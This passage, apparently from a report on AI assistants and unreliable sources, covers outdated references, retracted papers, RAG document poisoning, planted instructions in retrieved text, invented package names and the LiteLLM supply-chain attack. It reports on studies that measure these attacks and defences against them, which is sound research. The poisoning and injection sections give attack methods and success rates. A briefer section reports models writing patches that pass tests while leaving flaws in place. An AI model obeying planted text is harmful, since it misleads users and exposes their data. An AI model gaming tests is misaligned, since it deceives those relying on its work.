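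Alfredo Moreira-Rosa disagreed, arguing that nobody asks whether a contributor had help from a friend, so reviewers should judge the quality of the code and ban people who flood the project with bad work. Chen replied that contributors should acknowledge a friend's substantial help too. Niels Voss pointed out that people will hide their use of AI if reviewers treat work worse just because AI assisted with it. Others asked where to draw the line, since many contributors use AI to complete a line or fix a typo. Yakov Pechersky suggested requiring disclosure at least when AI had written a new definition or the statement of a theorem.

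Mathlib's rule is broader. The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* asks contributors who use AI to say which tools they used and how. They must also understand everything the AI wrote and be able to vouch for all the code. According to the guide, AI-written code fell short of Mathlib's standards "by a large margin" as of March 2026. Python's *Guidelines for using AI tools* welcome disclosure but don't require it. They do expect contributors to explain their changes in their own words.

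Some Lean projects also list the AI tool as a co-author in the version history. This helps an auditor more than a remark in a discussion does, because it stays attached to the change. But it depends on the contributor's honesty, and it doesn't show which existing theorems or programs the model drew on.

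## Sources that have gone out of date

An assistant can cite a real document, quote it accurately and still give a wrong answer, because the document was correct when someone checked it but has since become outdated.

Sources go out of date in several ways, and the way it happens determines which earlier answers need correcting. When British Columbia stopped changing its clocks, the old rules became wrong only for later dates, so an old answer about a meeting in January 2025 still holds. When a standards body publishes a new edition, or a library's maintainers deprecate a function (tell programmers to stop using it), the old version usually works as before, and may still be the right one for a city or a project that hasn't switched. Retractions and newly discovered flaws are worse because the source was usually wrong from the start, so everyone who relied on it has to recheck their work.

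### Stale sources and stale models

Suppose an assistant wrongly says in December 2026 that Vancouver is eight hours behind London. It may have used a copy of the time zone database that predates the change in Vancouver's time (a stale source), or it may have answered from outdated memory (a stale model). Updating the copy prevents the error only if the assistant consults it.

To tell the two apart, a developer can put the province's announcement in the model's input. If the assistant answers seven hours, it can use a current source, and the earlier error came from an outdated copy or from not looking up the source. If it still answers eight, it is relying too much on its memory.

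Newer training data only partly solves the problem. Nearly everything written about Vancouver's clocks dates from before March 2026, so the old rule probably appears far more often than the new one even in the data for a model trained that summer.

### Code for the right version

Someone who keeps an adapted copy of a library has to add each of the library's later changes by hand. *SWE-Chain* (2026) tests agents on a similar task, using 155 upgrades across 12 series of past releases from nine Python packages. For each upgrade, an agent received a description of the next release and had to change the package's code to match, without access to the real release. It then started the next upgrade from its own code, so its mistakes carried over.

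One measure was the share of upgrade tests passed, meaning tests that the old release fails and the new one passes. Another was

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{upgrade tests passed}}{\text{upgrade tests passed} + \text{working tests broken}}$$

Nine combinations of model and tools passed 44.8% of the upgrade tests on average. Their average precision was 65.4%, meaning they broke about one working test for every two upgrade tests they passed. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, passed 60.8% and broke about one working test for every four upgrade tests it passed.

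On one series of releases, of the testing tool pytest, *SWE-Chain* also varied the description:

| Description of the upgrade | Opus 4.7: upgrade tests passed | Opus 4.7: precision | GPT-5.5: upgrade tests passed | GPT-5.5: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release notes and linked discussions | 44.5% | 8.9% | 47.4% | 9.9% |
| Problem statements only | 62.6% | 7.8% | 44.5% | 9.5% |
| Problem statements, expectations and constraints | 66.1% | 88.1% | 53.4% | 92.1% |

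When given the release notes, both models broke nine or ten working tests for each upgrade test they passed. Release notes list changes, but an agent also needs to know which existing behavior to preserve.

These models date from the spring of 2026, and stronger ones have come out since. The task is also harder than an ordinary upgrade, in which a programmer installs the maintainers' new release and fixes only the calls that no longer work. The results are better evidence of how much work it takes to maintain a private copy, which is one drawback of copying code to avoid a dependency.

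A project may have pinned an older release of a library, so the newest one isn't always the right target. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) tests whether models can write Python for a particular version of a library. Each problem comes with starter code and information about the dependencies, and hidden tests run the finished code. The benchmark covers models on their own, models with retrieval, agents and commercial coding assistants. Running the code matters because a call that is correct in one version can look just as plausible in a version that lacks the function.

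Deprecated functions are harder to catch by running the code, because they usually still work. For example, Python's `datetime.utcnow()` returns the current UTC time without a time zone attached, so other code can treat it as local time. Python's developers deprecated it in version 3.12 and recommend `datetime.now(timezone.utc)` instead, but the old call kept working, so a test that passed before would still pass.

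*LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024) found that every model it tested had trouble with deprecated functions when completing code. The amount of trouble depended partly on the surrounding code and partly on how the library had changed, so an assistant adding to an old file may be more likely to continue in the old style. Those models are now well out of date, and an agent that can run code can check for deprecated calls by making Python treat deprecation warnings as errors. This finds only calls that the tests reach and for which the maintainers added a warning.

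### Old and new documents in the same search

A search engine that ranks pages by meaning has little reason to prefer the current one. An old page about Vancouver's clocks and a new one share most of their words. Suppose 12 pages match a question equally well, ten of them out of date, and the system passes five to the model at random. The chance that none of the five is current is

$$\binom{10}{5} \Big/ \binom{12}{5} = \frac{252}{792} \approx 32\%$$

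Giving the model more pages lowers this chance, but it then has to choose between pages that contradict each other. *HoH* (2025) tested this situation with questions about facts that had changed. Outdated passages substantially lowered accuracy by distracting models from the correct information. They could also lead a model to a potentially harmful answer even when the current information was available. So adding the new document to an index isn't enough if the old one stays there without a label marking it as outdated.

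Deleting every old document would also cause problems, because some questions are about the past. A lawyer handling a dispute over a 2019 contract may need the law as it stood in 2019. The system has to use documents that apply to the period the question is about. STARA failed to do this when it applied a Michigan formula that covered only old claims.

Retracted papers are also difficult because citation scores can miss the retraction. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of hydroxychloroquine in Covid-19 patients, and three of its four authors retracted it two weeks later because they could no longer vouch for the data. An assistant that cites the study today cites a real paper that supports its sentence, so it would get perfect results on both of the citation scores that Gao, Yen and colleagues proposed.

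*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) points out that scholars missed retractions even before chatbots, because they read an archived copy from before the retraction or a Wikipedia page that relied on the retracted article. It examines how often models without internet access can report that a journal has retracted an article. When a model fails to mention a retraction, a different prompt could bring out the warning if the model learned of it in training; otherwise, only a lookup will help. Training can't cover later retractions, so an assistant that cites research needs to look up a paper's status every time it cites one.

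### Flaws that come to light later

Such discoveries were unusually common in software in 2026. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, reports that the security company VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 newly recorded flaws between January and mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck says researchers found most of them with the help of AI. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that a separate tracker had listed 97,664 by 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025.

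Many of the flaws had been there for years, and people now have better tools for finding them, so the surge doesn't mean that software suddenly got worse. By November, attackers may know much more about a library that the charity pinned in January, even though its code hasn't changed.

Attackers use only a small share of recorded flaws, about 1.4% by VulnCheck's count, and that share has stayed stable. Google counted far fewer exploited flaws, 141 from January to August, so the two must use different criteria. That 141 already exceeds Google's total of 127 for all of 2025, as Greig (2026) reports in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*. Google's researchers also found that attackers are getting better at using AI to study patches, which show where the old version was weak. Publishing a fix can therefore increase the risk for anyone who doesn't install it.

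Fixing security flaws takes longer than finding them. In April, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers access to the company's models to find flaws in important software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's analysis of the project's public ledger. By 2 November, the project had 37,966 findings, of which the ledger listed 7,349. Removing duplicates and withdrawn reports left 5,276. Anthropic had marked 217 of these as fixed, and another 4,866 were with the maintainers.

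The figure of 217 is probably too low. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) compared it with Anthropic's dashboard, which counts 629 findings that maintainers have patched, including those 217. VulnCheck itself notes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Anthropic updates the ledger only in infrequent batches. VulnCheck also sells data about vulnerabilities, as Cornelißen points out. Even so, 629 is only about 12% of the 5,087 findings the dashboard lists as reported to maintainers.

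Some unfixed reports don't describe real flaws, though. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports through the project. Of the 34 Stenberg had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor ones. Maintainers also have to spend time on false reports, which delays real fixes.

Software maintainers may soon have less time to fix flaws before they are made public. In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest.

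Mathematics that people have relied on for years can turn out to be weak. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered weaknesses in some of the encryption methods that internet security depends on. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the methods. The companies said that the weaknesses aren't an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. Those standards are meant to withstand quantum computers and use different mathematics. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

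The statement doesn't name the affected methods, so an assistant can't check whether a given library uses any of them. When someone asks the assistant to choose an encryption library, it can still follow the public advice and prefer one that supports NIST's post-quantum standards.

But a new design isn't automatically safer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a July attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme built to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected. The result was fairly easy to check because the attack runs in a few hours on a weaker version of HAWK and anyone can see whether it recovers the keys. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) contrasts this with a subtler result about the cipher AES, where a Lean proof could help but experts would often have to check that the theorem matches the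 intended claim. A claim that a trusted source is broken needs checking before anyone acts on it, just as the reports to curl do.

### What an assistant can check before relying on a source

Before it uses a source, an assistant can compare the date or version with the newest one. This would catch an outdated copy of a time zone database, such as one from 2025. But the date on a web page often records when somebody last edited the page, not when anyone last checked the facts. An old date isn't evidence of an error either, since Eisenstein's criterion was proved in the nineteenth century and is still correct.

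Next, the assistant can look for a link to a replacement. The documents that define internet protocols, called RFCs, never change after publication, but their publisher's index lists the later RFCs that make them obsolete. The entry for RFC 2616, which defined the web protocol HTTP in 1999, leads to a set of documents from 2014, whose entries lead to replacements from 2022, so the assistant has to follow the links to the end. If it has only the text of RFC 2616, it won't see any link. Such links also depend on the publisher knowing about the replacement, and they can't show which edition of a building code a particular city enforces.

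The assistant can check whether a research paper has been retracted by looking up its identifier in a public list such as the Retraction Watch Database. This misses papers that a journal should have retracted but hasn't, and journals can be slow to act, as they were with the fabricated references that the Columbia team found. It also misses reviews and guidelines that look sound but relied on a retracted study, unless the assistant checks their references too.

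Some sources come with an expiry date. The time zone database includes a list of leap seconds, which are occasional one-second corrections to clocks. The list expires because the responsible service announces leap seconds only about six months ahead, and a program can refuse to use an expired list. Expiry dates work well for changes that come on a schedule, but nobody could have set one in anticipation of British Columbia's announcement. A source can also expire when nothing in it has changed, but that leads only to an unnecessary check.

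After an upgrade, people can rerun the proofs and tests. Lean will reject a proof that no longer works, which is how Lean Pool's agents knew what to repair when they moved to a new version. But if the upgrade changed a definition, the proof may still pass while the theorem now means something else. Tests can also pass when a problem remains. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious vulnerabilities under a range of conditions, some with incorrect or incomplete information. Few patches blocked every known exploit without wrongly changing the program's behavior. Some added a fragile safeguard that satisfied the tests but left the cause in place. Passing the old tests is therefore weak evidence that a flaw is gone, though these cases were deliberately complex and simpler repairs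 may go better.

### How often to check again

All of these checks cost something, so it isn't sensible to run every one before every answer. Suppose a check costs $c$, the source goes wrong $\lambda$ times a year on average, and relying on a wrong source costs $h$ per year. If someone checks every $T$ years, a fault lasts for $T/2$ on average before the next check. The total cost per year is then roughly

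$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{\lambda h T}{2}, \quad\text{which is lowest when}\quad T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda h}}$$

If checking the charity's library costs 1 dollar, a relevant flaw appears once every two years and an unfixed flaw costs 100 dollars a year, the treasurer should check about every ten weeks. If flaws appear twice as often, the interval falls to about seven weeks. The number of flaws recorded across all software doubled in 2026, but the rate for any one library may have changed much more or much less.

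The formula assumes that every check detects the fault and that someone fixes it at once. For a library, a scanner can compare the lockfile with new advisories every night, so $c$ is almost zero. Some teams then wait a few days before installing the fix, in case the new release is malicious. For a clinical guideline, checking may require a doctor to read the new edition, so $c$ is much higher, but $h$ is also much higher if the old dose can harm a patient.

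## Sources that have been tampered with

Sources go out of date, but someone can also make a source wrong on purpose. The more people and assistants defer to a source, the more an attacker gains by altering it. If a thousand charities install the same library for reading bank statements, one malicious release can reach all of them, whereas an attacker would have to find a flaw in each program separately if every charity had its own.

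A good track record offers little protection, because it was earned before the attacker's new release or document appeared. The harm can also be much larger than in the treasurer's earlier sums. An ordinary bug in the statement reader might cost 200 dollars, but malicious code in it could take every password stored on the computer.

### Planting false documents

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested how few false texts an attacker needs to change a RAG system's answers. They used three collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts each, chose 100 questions for each collection, and had GPT-4 make up a wrong answer to each question. Then they added five short texts supporting each wrong answer. In the harder version, the attacker could not see the collection, the search engine or the model.

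With GPT-4 writing the answers, the system gave the planted answer to 97%, 93% and 92% of the questions in the three collections. The rate was at least 88% for all eight models tested. To work, a planted text has to rank highly in the search and also lead the model to give the planted answer. Texts that only ranked highly changed 2% to 6% of answers.

In this test, the system retrieved only five texts per question, which helped the attacker because the model usually saw almost nothing except the five planted texts. When Zou and colleagues had the system retrieve more, some of the texts were genuine and the attack succeeded less often. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) says that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the right answer.

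A single planted document can still be enough. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) compared five attacks that each add one short document, using only questions the system had already answered correctly. The attacks' average success rates ranged from 55% to 84% on four smaller or cheaper models, and from 43% to 65% on GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash. The system again retrieved five texts, so four were genuine, though perhaps few of those contained the right answer.

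The most successful attack on GPT-5.5 presented the right answer as out of date. It worked on 69% to 91% of questions, depending on the collection. A model can't easily reject such a claim from memory, because facts do change, as Vancouver's time did.

These rates may be too high, because both studies counted an attack as successful whenever the planted answer appeared in the response, even if the model mentioned it only to reject it. When Zou and colleagues checked GPT-4's answers on one collection by hand, the success rate fell only from 97% to 92%. The difference would be larger for newer models if they discuss conflicting sources more often, as they may.

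### Defending against false documents

Zhurekbay and colleagues also tested five defences. The table gives the share of responses that contained the planted answer, averaged over the five attacks and three collections:

| Defence | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 69% | 46% |
| Reword the question before searching | 70% | 65% | 42% |
| Remove passages that seem inconsistent | 57% | 53% | 33% |
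| Tell the model to judge passages critically | 20% | 21% | 17% |
| Answer from separate groups of passages, then vote | 21% | 16% | 9% |
| Have the model reconcile passages with its own knowledge | 8% | 58% | 43% |

Voting limits the damage one tampered document can do, because the document can influence only its own group. With GPT-5.2, attacks still succeeded against voting 35% of the time on HotpotQA, one of the Wikipedia collections, compared with 17% and 11% on the others. HotpotQA's questions often need facts from two documents, so putting those documents in separate groups may have prevented the model from finding the right answer.

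Having the model reconcile the passages with its own knowledge was the best defence for GPT-5.2 but did little for the other two models. It could also lead a model with outdated knowledge to reject a correct passage. An assistant trained on Vancouver's old clock rules might dismiss the province's announcement of new ones as a planted document. An assistant often can't tell from a correction's wording whether it is genuine, so it has to consider who published it.

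The table doesn't show how often a defence spoils a good answer. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) compared responses to the same questions with and without planted text, and with and without a defence. They found that defences prevented some attacks but introduced the attacker's answer in other cases. Which defence looked best depended partly on whether they counted every mention of the planted answer or only endorsements of it.

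*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) cites a benchmark of 13 poisoning methods and seven defences in which combined defences worked better than single ones but still left some risk.

Planted text can contain instructions to the model as well as false facts. One of the five attacks in *DenialRAG* used such instructions and succeeded on 91% to 99% of questions with GPT-5.2. Telling the model to judge passages critically reduced this to between 14% and 23%. A more general safeguard is to treat retrieved text as data, so that the assistant may use a page's contents in its answer but never obeys commands in it. As further protection, developers can prevent an assistant that reads unfamiliar pages from sending messages or seeing passwords. Treating text as data doesn't stop the assistant from repeating a false date, however, because it may still use the page's contents in its answer.

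### Propaganda in search results

Outside the laboratory, the best-known case is Pravda, a Moscow-based network of websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, believes the network aims to influence chatbots rather than persuade readers directly. When NewsGuard asked leading chatbots about false stories from the network, the chatbots repeated the stories in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. The network had 150 domains and had published about 3.6 million articles.

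Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower rates. In April 2025 they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, running each prompt on each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 responses, 21 (5%) supported the false claim. A Pravda site was referred to in 34 responses (8%), but only four of those used it to support a false claim.

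Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters. They also say NewsGuard confused repeating a claim with flagging it, although The Decoder's breakdown lists debunked claims separately. Their own 416 responses came from only 13 prompts, three of which were about claims that reputable outlets had already widely debunked, so the 5% would probably change with a different selection.

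The references to Pravda sites came from narrow prompts. NewsGuard's questions produced 14, and questions about details that only Pravda stories covered produced 20. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame "data voids", subjects on which reputable sources have published little, and see this as evidence against the idea that Russia has successfully manipulated the chatbots. But an attacker can look for such gaps and fill them, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create one. NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi also wrote about propaganda that exploits these gaps, in *AI and Data Voids* (2025). The two sides seem to disagree more about how often this happens than about how it works.

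An assistant can look for agreement between sources, provided they are independent. If three sources each have an independent 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least two are false is

$$3(0.05)^2(0.95) + (0.05)^3 \approx 0.7\%$$

If one organisation writes all three pages, the chance is still 5%, even if it publishes them on different domains. The assistant therefore has to trace where the information on each page came from, which is difficult because many pages don't cite their sources.

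Developers can also limit searches to an allowlist, a list of approved sources. This would exclude the Pravda sites, but also a reliable local newspaper that nobody had thought to add. When no approved source covers a subject, the assistant can say so instead of relying on whatever else it finds. This is the best available answer when nobody has debunked a false story.

### Package names that models invent

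A model can help an attacker by recommending a software package that doesn't exist. PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, and npm, its JavaScript counterpart, let anyone publish under an unused name. An attacker who learns which names models tend to invent can publish malicious code under one of them. The next programmer who follows the same suggestion then installs the malicious code.

Seth Larson suggested the name "slopsquatting" for this attack while he and Nesbitt were discussing how registries' logs of failed requests could reveal the most valuable names to register (Nesbitt, 2025, *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*).

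Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models invent packages. They collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models and asked each model which packages its code needed. Of the 2.23 million package names, 19.7% were not in the registries, and these included 205,474 different names. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named, compared with 21.7% for open models.

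An attacker benefits most from names that a model invents repeatedly. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the model repeated the name all ten times, and in 39% it never repeated it.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the test in April 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models mentioned did not exist, and 2.2% to 3.4% of responses contained at least one nonexistent package. The best commercial model in the earlier study had a rate of 3.59%, so commercial models had hardly improved in two years, while DeepSeek's open model had caught up with them.

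All five models invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker could reach several companies' customers by registering one of them. Of these names, 54 differ from a real package's name by a single edit. Four others are in a part of npm where only one organisation can publish.

Churilov's list of shared names was public by accident from April to November, so Churilov could check whether attackers would use it. By November, somebody had registered one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 other invented names, about 1% of each group. With only 104 published names, the study could have missed a rise to anything below about 10%. Churilov didn't inspect most of the registered packages, and researchers sometimes register such names to protect people, but at least one package contained malware. The models also recommended at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries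 removed it.

These figures suggest that roughly one response in 3,000 would name an invented package that somebody registers within six months, if common and rare invented names were equally likely to be registered. An attacker would choose the common ones, which raises the risk. But the models were answering from memory, whereas an agent that tries to install an unregistered package gets an error and can look for the right one.

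Retrieving relevant package information for the model helps too. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), this reduced the share of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5% across eight models, some of them small. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes checking package names as the model writes them.

Checking only that a package exists is a poor defence, because the check passes once an attacker has registered the name. Before installing an unfamiliar package, an assistant can find out when it first appeared and whether a known project's official documentation links to it.

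### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM, a real library for calling language models, had over 95 million downloads a month. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI.

In *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, Willison (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its automated checks. Attackers had already compromised Trivy and probably used it to steal the LiteLLM maintainers' credentials for publishing on PyPI.

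The malicious code collected passwords, cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and other secrets. In version 1.82.7 it ran when a program loaded part of LiteLLM. In 1.82.8 it ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. According to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, by the software company Mozilla.ai, LiteLLM's public source code on GitHub was clean throughout. The attackers had uploaded their versions directly to PyPI, so reviewers who read the GitHub code would have found nothing wrong.

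The LiteLLM attack was discovered partly by luck. In FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack*, the engineer who got PyPI to block the package recounts that they were at first using Claude Code to investigate a frozen laptop. A bug in the malware had made a machine crash, and without that bug the attack might have gone unnoticed for days or weeks.

Willison reports that Daniel Hnyk counted 46,996 downloads of the two malicious LiteLLM versions in the 46 minutes they were available. Automated systems often download the same package many times, so this is not the number of victims. Hnyk also found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which had no version restriction that would have excluded the malicious releases.

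A week later, attackers published malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript package for sending web requests. The package, which has no connection with the news site, had 101 million downloads a week. The attackers added a dependency that contained the malware, so a programmer could have reviewed all of axios's own code without finding it.

### Writing simple functions instead of importing them

On the day of the LiteLLM attack, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy responded with a post that began "Software horror", part of which KOCPC reproduced. *Andrej Karpathy Warns of "Software Horror" After Massive Python Supply Chain Attack* reports his argument that installing any package can bring in a poisoned one from anywhere among its dependencies. He concluded that programmers should have a language model "yoink" simple functions, meaning copy what they do into the program, instead of importing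 a library for them.

The number of packages does matter. If each of $n$ packages has an independent chance $q$ of releasing a malicious version that reaches the user within a year, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

With $q = 0.1\%$, the risk is 9.5% for 100 packages and 3.9% for 40. An eight-line package adds as much to $n$ as an 80,000-line one, and its publisher's account may be just as easy to steal, but it saves the programmer much less work. If 60 of the 100 packages do something trivial, replacing them takes little work and removes more than half of the risk.

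The same reasoning doesn't extend to large libraries. LiteLLM connects programs to many companies' models, and somebody has to update it when those companies change their services. An assistant could write the small part that a program using only one model might need, but a program using twenty would need most of LiteLLM rewritten and someone to maintain it. Cryptography and web frameworks are worse candidates for replacement, since generated versions have already had serious flaws in login tokens and caching.

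Programmers can also avoid much of the risk while keeping the library. A project pinned to LiteLLM 1.82.6 would not have installed either malicious version. Running the program in isolation from the rest of the computer would have protected the user's personal passwords and wallets, but not the keys to the user's AI accounts, which LiteLLM needs to work.

Karpathy's advice is therefore sound for the simple functions it was about, and it matches Cox's advice about small dependencies. For anything larger, an assistant has to weigh the risk from a malicious release against the flaws and upkeep of new code. Pinning and isolation reduce that risk, which strengthens the case for using a library.

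### Pinning and allowlists for packages

Pinning an exact version works best when the pin includes a hash. An attacker who steals a publishing account may be able to add a new file to an old release. An installer could then accept that file if the pin gives only the version number, but the file would not match a recorded hash. In July 2026, PyPI began rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old, which mostly prevents this attack. Larson said that, as far as PyPI's staff knew, nobody had yet carried it out.

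Mozilla.ai also recommends a private copy of the registry that contains only approved package versions. An assistant limited to this copy can't install a package that a model has just invented, even if an attacker has registered it. Approving packages by name alone isn't enough, because many companies would have approved LiteLLM and so let in its malicious releases. Someone also has to review each addition to the copy, and programmers may be tempted to bypass it if updates are slow. Mozilla.ai offers a competitor to LiteLLM, but these recommendations apply equally to its own product.

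Package maintainers can protect their users by replacing long-lived publishing passwords with a system like PyPI's trusted publishing, which ties releases to a particular automated process. Willison describes Filippo Valsorda's survey of 18 compromises of open-source projects in 2024 and 2025, which supports this. Five began with phishing, about five with stolen long-lived credentials, and four with unsafe automated workflows. One involved an expired web domain. In the other three, a maintainer gave access to someone who turned out to be untrustworthy, which trusted publishing would not have prevented.

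### Waiting before an upgrade

Another defence is to install a new release only after it has been public for a few days, so that other people have time to discover anything malicious. Programmers call this a dependency cooldown. Waiting even one day would have avoided the LiteLLM attack. Between September 2025 and April 2026, most of the main installation tools for Python and JavaScript added or improved an option for cooldowns.

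Waiting works only if somebody finds the problem in time. Somebody noticed the LiteLLM malware because it crashed a machine, and stealthier malware might stay hidden through a four-day wait. If nearly everyone waited, fewer users would run into problems early, and finding them would depend more on people and programs that inspect new releases without relying on them.

Waiting also delays security fixes, while attackers may already be studying them. Suppose $m$ is the chance that a release is malicious and that someone discovers this within $d$ days. Let $r$ be the chance per day that an attacker exploits a flaw in the user's current version that the release would fix. If both kinds of attack would do the same harm, waiting is better when

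$$m > r\,d$$

If $m = 0.1\%$, waiting four days reduces the risk only when $r$ is below 0.025% a day. For a release that only adds features, $r$ is zero, so waiting reduces the risk. If attackers are already using the flaw against programs like the user's, $r$ could easily be 1% a day, and the user should install the fix at once.

It is therefore better to wait by default, with an exception when a security advisory covers the installed version, than to apply the same waiting period to every release. Tools such as pnpm and Yarn let users exempt particular packages from the wait. The decision should not rest on the release notes alone, because an attacker who can publish a malicious release can also describe it as an urgent fix. An advisory in a separate database, such as GitHub's, is harder to fake, and an assistant can check it before skipping the wait.

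## Training a model to look things up and rely on what it finds

An assistant can avoid a malicious package by checking an advisory, or an outdated clock rule by calling the time zone database, but only if it runs the check. Developers can train a model to look things up when needed and to base its answer on what it finds. Most of the methods below deal with short factual questions, so it is uncertain how well they work for code and proofs.

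### When memory is likely to fail

Models make the most mistakes about subjects that few people write about. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) tested ten models on 14,000 questions and measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a version of GPT-3 was right 19% of the time, and the far smaller GPT-Neo 6B was right 15% of the time. Making models larger mainly improved their memory of popular subjects.

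*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why models get facts wrong. A model can learn spelling from patterns in its training text, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it has to learn each one separately. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the theory predicts that a model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong immediately after its initial training, even if the text contains no errors.

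Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but most tests discourage this. Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores higher by guessing. They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model with a chance $p$ of being right then expects to score

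$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $p > t$. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. This is Chow's rule for declining, rewritten as a way of marking exams. Giving the model a search engine doesn't solve the problem, because under ordinary marking it should still guess whenever the search finds nothing.

Searching every time isn't ideal either. *When Not to Trust Language Models* compared GPT-3's answers with and without a retrieved passage:

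| | Right with the passage | Wrong with the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong from memory | 17% | 49% |

Retrieval raised accuracy from 34% to 41%, but always choosing the better of the answers given with and without retrieval would have raised it to 51%. Retrieval turned a right answer into a wrong one in 10% of cases, and in those cases the retrieved passage contained the right answer only 14% of the time. Searching only when the subject's popularity was below a threshold recovered some of this loss and could halve the cost of using GPT-3.

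Most requests don't come with a popularity score, so a more general trigger for searching is the model's own uncertainty. In *PAIRS* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a model answers once directly and once after writing itself a background passage, and searches only if the two answers differ. Across six sets of questions, it searched about 75% of the time and gave exactly the right answer to 35.0%, compared with 33.7% for ordinary RAG. But the gain came from a better method of choosing documents. With that method and a search for every question, accuracy was 35.6%, so skipping a quarter of the searches lowered accuracy by about half a point.

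Agreement also can't reveal an outdated memory. A model that learned Vancouver's old clock rules would probably answer 17:00 both times.

In *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs*, Shakya, Hartl and colleagues (2026) let a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, decide during its reasoning whether to search a collection of mathematical texts. They gave it a prompt that allowed searching and did no extra training. GSM8K contains school word problems, and MATH-500 contains much harder problems.

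| Problems solved | No search | Documents always added | Model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.1% | 75.8% | 83.2% |
| MATH-500 | 44.2% | 42.4% | 50.6% |

In one problem the model had to factor $x^8+3x^4-4$ completely. Without search it assumed that $x^4+4$ had no factors and got the wrong answer. With search it looked up an identity named after Sophie Germain and found

$$x^4+4 = (x^2+2x+2)(x^2-2x+2)$$

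The model put Germain's name in its query, so it already half remembered what it needed.

The model did best on the problems where it chose not to search, solving 84.2% of these on GSM8K and 63.7% on MATH-500. Shakya and colleagues compare the 63.7% with the 44.2% that the model solved without a search tool, a gain of 19.5 points. But the 44.2% covers all the problems, and the ones where the model chose not to search were easier than average, because it searched on 14% of the easiest problems and 60% of the hardest.

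On MATH-500, search fixed 25 wrong answers and made 25 correct ones wrong. If the model searched on all 50 of those problems, then without the tool it would have solved about 53% of the problems where it didn't search, and a fairer estimate of the gain on those is about 10 points. Searching can't have caused that gain, but the two methods used different prompts, which may have. On the hardest problems, the version that could search solved slightly fewer, 21.6% instead of 23.9%.

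### Learning from people's preferences

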